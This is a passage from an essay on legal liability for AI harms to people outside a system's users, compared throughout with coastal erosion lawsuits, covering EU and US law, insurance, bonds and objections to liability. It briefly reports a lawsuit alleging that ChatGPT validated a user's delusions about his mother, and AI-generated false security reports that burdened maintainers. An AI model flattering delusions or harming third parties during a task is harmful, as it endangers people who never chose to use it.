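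Several provisions would have helped the owners at St. Joseph. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. This rule doesn't help with causes no company is responsible for, such as rising seas or an advice office's budget cuts.

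But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and data loss, and it excludes property and data used only for work. It would not compensate a friend who never got an apology or the maintainers who sorted through false reports of security flaws.

Claims also normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Under a ten-year limit, neighbours of the Westhampton groins could not have claimed for the shore's fastest retreat, which came after the first decade. A company that substantially modifies an AI system restarts the ten years, which should help claimants because developers update their systems often.

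In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. National law would still have defined which losses counted, and some countries compensate kinds of loss that the product directive doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

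### American cases and bills

American courts have begun to apply product liability to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide whether the design was defective.

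In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. It alleges that ChatGPT validated the son's delusions, including the belief that Adams was conspiring against him. This case is closer to displaced harm because Adams had no part in the conversations and could not have corrected them with a thumbs-down. To win, the estate will have to separate the chatbot's influence from the son's illness and his own decision, which is harder than dividing responsibility for erosion among jetties and storms.

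Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives some companies a partial equivalent of the Corps's immunity by protecting online services from liability for content that other people provide. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether it also covers how a service ranks that content. One allowed a claim against TikTok in 2024 over a video its algorithm recommended to a child, while another rejected a claim against Facebook's owner in 2025. A chatbot's developer has a weaker case for protection because the chatbot generates its own answers.

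U.S. senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish how those systems work.

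S 358, a 2025 Rhode Island bill, most directly addressed harm to people outside the measured region. It would have made developers strictly liable to non-users when an AI system did something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful for a human. Victims would still have had to prove causation, but not that the developer was careless. The bill would not have covered harm from conduct that the law permits in humans. For example, a person may advise a driver to take a residential street, so a navigation app presumably could too.

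California has barred one defence that resembles the town's at Montauk. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, does lose control of the copies. But *Cangemi* would be a poor precedent for that developer, because the town had neither built the jetties nor known of the erosion when it gave them up, whereas a developer builds the model and can test it before release. The developer's strongest defence would be that somebody else later changed the model and the change caused the harm.

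### Insurance and bonds

A court judgment against a company is worth little if the company can't pay it. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to buy a $20 million precaution that would eliminate the danger.

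In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages when a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still can. Weil also proposes that legislators require liability insurance. Insurers could then charge more for dangerous systems and refuse to cover the worst, if they have enough data to tell how dangerous each system is. Some insurers are moving away from the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies.

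Insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it can't help the advice offices unless the law first gives them a claim. A bond can instead provide the money in advance. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that anyone starting a project with uncertain effects deposit enough to cover the largest damage that experts currently expect. The depositor gets the money back, with interest, as evidence shows that the damage is smaller than expected or hasn't happened. North Carolina's financial assurance rule for terminal groins also requires money to be provided in advance.

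The water company might deposit $90,000 before introducing its telephone system. After a year of counting visits, the offices would receive $30 for each extra visit and the company would get back the rest. The deposit would also give the company a reason to want the count finished, so that it could recover its money. At Oceanside, the government gained from delay because each year without a finished study postponed its bill.

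The table compares these approaches with the obstacles that defeated or delayed the coastal claims.

| Approach | Many small losses | Slow harm | Several causes | Immunity | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Rarely worth a lawsuit | Victims may run out of time | Victim must prove the link | Section 230 may apply | Depends on care before release |
| EU product directive | Purely financial loss excluded | Usually ends after 10 years | Court may presume the link | Non-commercial open-source software exempt | Maker answers for updates it controls |
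| Strict liability to non-users | Rarely worth a lawsuit | Victims may run out of time | Victim must prove the link | Federal law could override a state's | Carelessness need not be shown |
| Compulsory insurance | Only if the law allows a claim | Policy may have ended | Insurer can dispute the link | No help | Can pay after a company fails |
| Bond | Can pay for a shared repair | Held until monitoring ends | Still needs a baseline | Law can require payment without a lawsuit | Paid before release |

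A bond deals with more of these obstacles than the others, but somebody still has to set the amount and decide when to return it. If the amount is based on an optimistic forecast, like the one for Ocean Isle Beach, it will be too small. If it has to cover every conceivable loss, only the richest companies will be able to release anything. A bond also covers only groups that somebody identified in advance, so it suits a trial in ten towns much better than the worldwide release of a general chatbot.

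### The case against more liability

A company that has to pay for every harm but can't charge for every benefit may give up work that does more good than harm. In one version of the two-road example, the app saved 1,000 drivers five minutes each and made 200 residents lose five minutes each, a net gain of 4,000 minutes an hour. If the company behind the app had to pay the residents but couldn't charge the drivers, it would stop suggesting the side street, and that gain would be lost.

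The same could happen with security flaws. Making Anthropic pay for every hour that maintainers spend on false alarms would encourage it to check its reports more carefully. But it might also stop looking for flaws in projects that pay it nothing. Had it done so, the administrator login at Rocket.Chat would have stayed open longer. Volunteers who publish free software could not afford any liability, which is why the European directive exempts software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

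Full liability would not necessarily have stopped the work on the coast. At Montauk, the plan that included bypassing cost $15 million more than the plan for navigation alone. Boats in trouble have no other large harbour of refuge within 50 miles, so the harbour may well have been worth the extra cost. If it wasn't, the owners to the west were subsidizing a project that should not have gone ahead. Liability is most likely to deter useful work where most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it.

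Another objection is that liability duplicates regulation. A developer might pass an audit, follow its published framework and still lose in front of a jury that knows much less about AI than the auditor. Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, for instance because the losses are spread thinly or take years to appear.

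AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, but much of the displaced harm they cause is spread thinly over many people. Suppose a system wastes one minute a week for each of a million people, as in the previous section, and their time is worth $20 an hour. The harm is about $17 million a year, or $17 per person. Nobody will sue for $17, and a class action would need a legal injury, and lost minutes don't count as one. A regulator could charge the company and spend the money on reducing the harm, much as Section 111 pays for sand without requiring each owner to win a case.

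For now, the objection that liability duplicates regulation is weak for harms like these, because SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks. It would be stronger if a regulator required companies to measure displaced harm and pay for it. A court could then subtract what the company had already paid, as the trial court in *Banks* tried to do with the sand. To do that fairly, it would have to use the same estimate of the harm for both the damages and the deduction.
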